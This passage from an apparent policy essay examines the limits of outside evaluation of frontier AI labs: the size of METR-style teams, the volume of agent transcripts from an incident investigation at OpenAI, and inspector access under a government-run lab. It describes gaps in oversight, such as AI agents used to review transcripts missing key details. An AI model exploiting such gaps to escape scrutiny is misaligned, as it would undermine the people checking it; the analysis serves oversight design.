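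A small team may not be able to make full use of even generous access. In comments that Global Security Mag published in October, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, but Krell thinks the comparison counts against the company, because banks get whole teams and examiners have decades of practice. He expects six evaluators with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

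The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how large the problem can be. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Semafor reports that they found about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a fragment of text, averaging about three quarters of an English word). They also had more than 70,000 messages and files.

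If each transcript contained a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 30 working years to read them all. Three such readers could read about three transcripts in six days.

The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, but evaluators who used the laboratory's own model to investigate that model would be relying on the system they were meant to check.

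The pilots are good evidence that small teams can find problems without reading everything. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, one or two researchers found real weaknesses in three weeks. Inspectors who choose their own targets can also achieve a lot with few people, as the pollution regulator in Gujarat did. But in Krell's experience of security audits, two auditors make genuine findings in the areas they have time to reach, and people then treat the result as an assurance about the rest. His concern seems right, because the pilots are very weak evidence that a small team would find the most dangerous problem.

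A small team of evaluators depends heavily on company staff to tell it where to look. Von Arx says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI's list of approved staff may therefore hinder a team of six more than a team of sixty, which would have enough people to search at random.

Krell wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. Lack of money may no longer prevent this, at least for METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But the field is still a handful of small groups. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who will pay for the other evaluators, since they need a workable business model.

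### If governments owned the laboratory

Government evaluators currently depend on companies' invitations too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* describes its arrangements with the American and British AI institutes as voluntary agreements. If a joint laboratory's treaty guaranteed access, no manager could end an assessment silently, choose which engineers the inspectors met, or exclude the model's architecture from review. The inspectors could also report an engineer's unconfirmed account directly to the council, as long as they said it was unconfirmed.

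A right of access would also remove METR's main reason to be tactful. Inspectors who could return even if the laboratory disliked their last report would have less need to leave out unflattering claims.

But governments might publish much less than the companies now allow. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic and others in August 2026, but decided not to release it. The White House had also put the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of evaluating the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI wanted a civilian body in the Commerce Department to do it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

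Secrecy towards the public might be tolerable if every member government saw the full reports. But the members might also keep secrets from one another. If an intelligence agency of the largest member carried out the inspections, it could decide that the others should get only a summary. They would then know roughly as much about the full reports as the public knows about the 61 pages that OpenAI received from METR and Redwood. The treaty could borrow a rule from Anthropic's agreement with METR and let inspectors tell every member that something was missing from a report and whether they thought the omission was justified.

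The council might also struggle to hire independent inspectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people in the world could do this work well. If half are citizens of member countries, 60% of those can get a security clearance, and a third of that group have no recent ties to the laboratory or its contractors, 20 people are left. The team proposed earlier needs 20 inspectors, so all of them would have to accept, and the laboratory would be trying to hire the same people as researchers.

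Critics of OpenAI's terms could compare them with Anthropic's. If the joint laboratory replaced its private rivals, as some of its supporters would like, the council would have no other laboratory's terms for comparison and might take years to notice that its inspectors were seeing too little.
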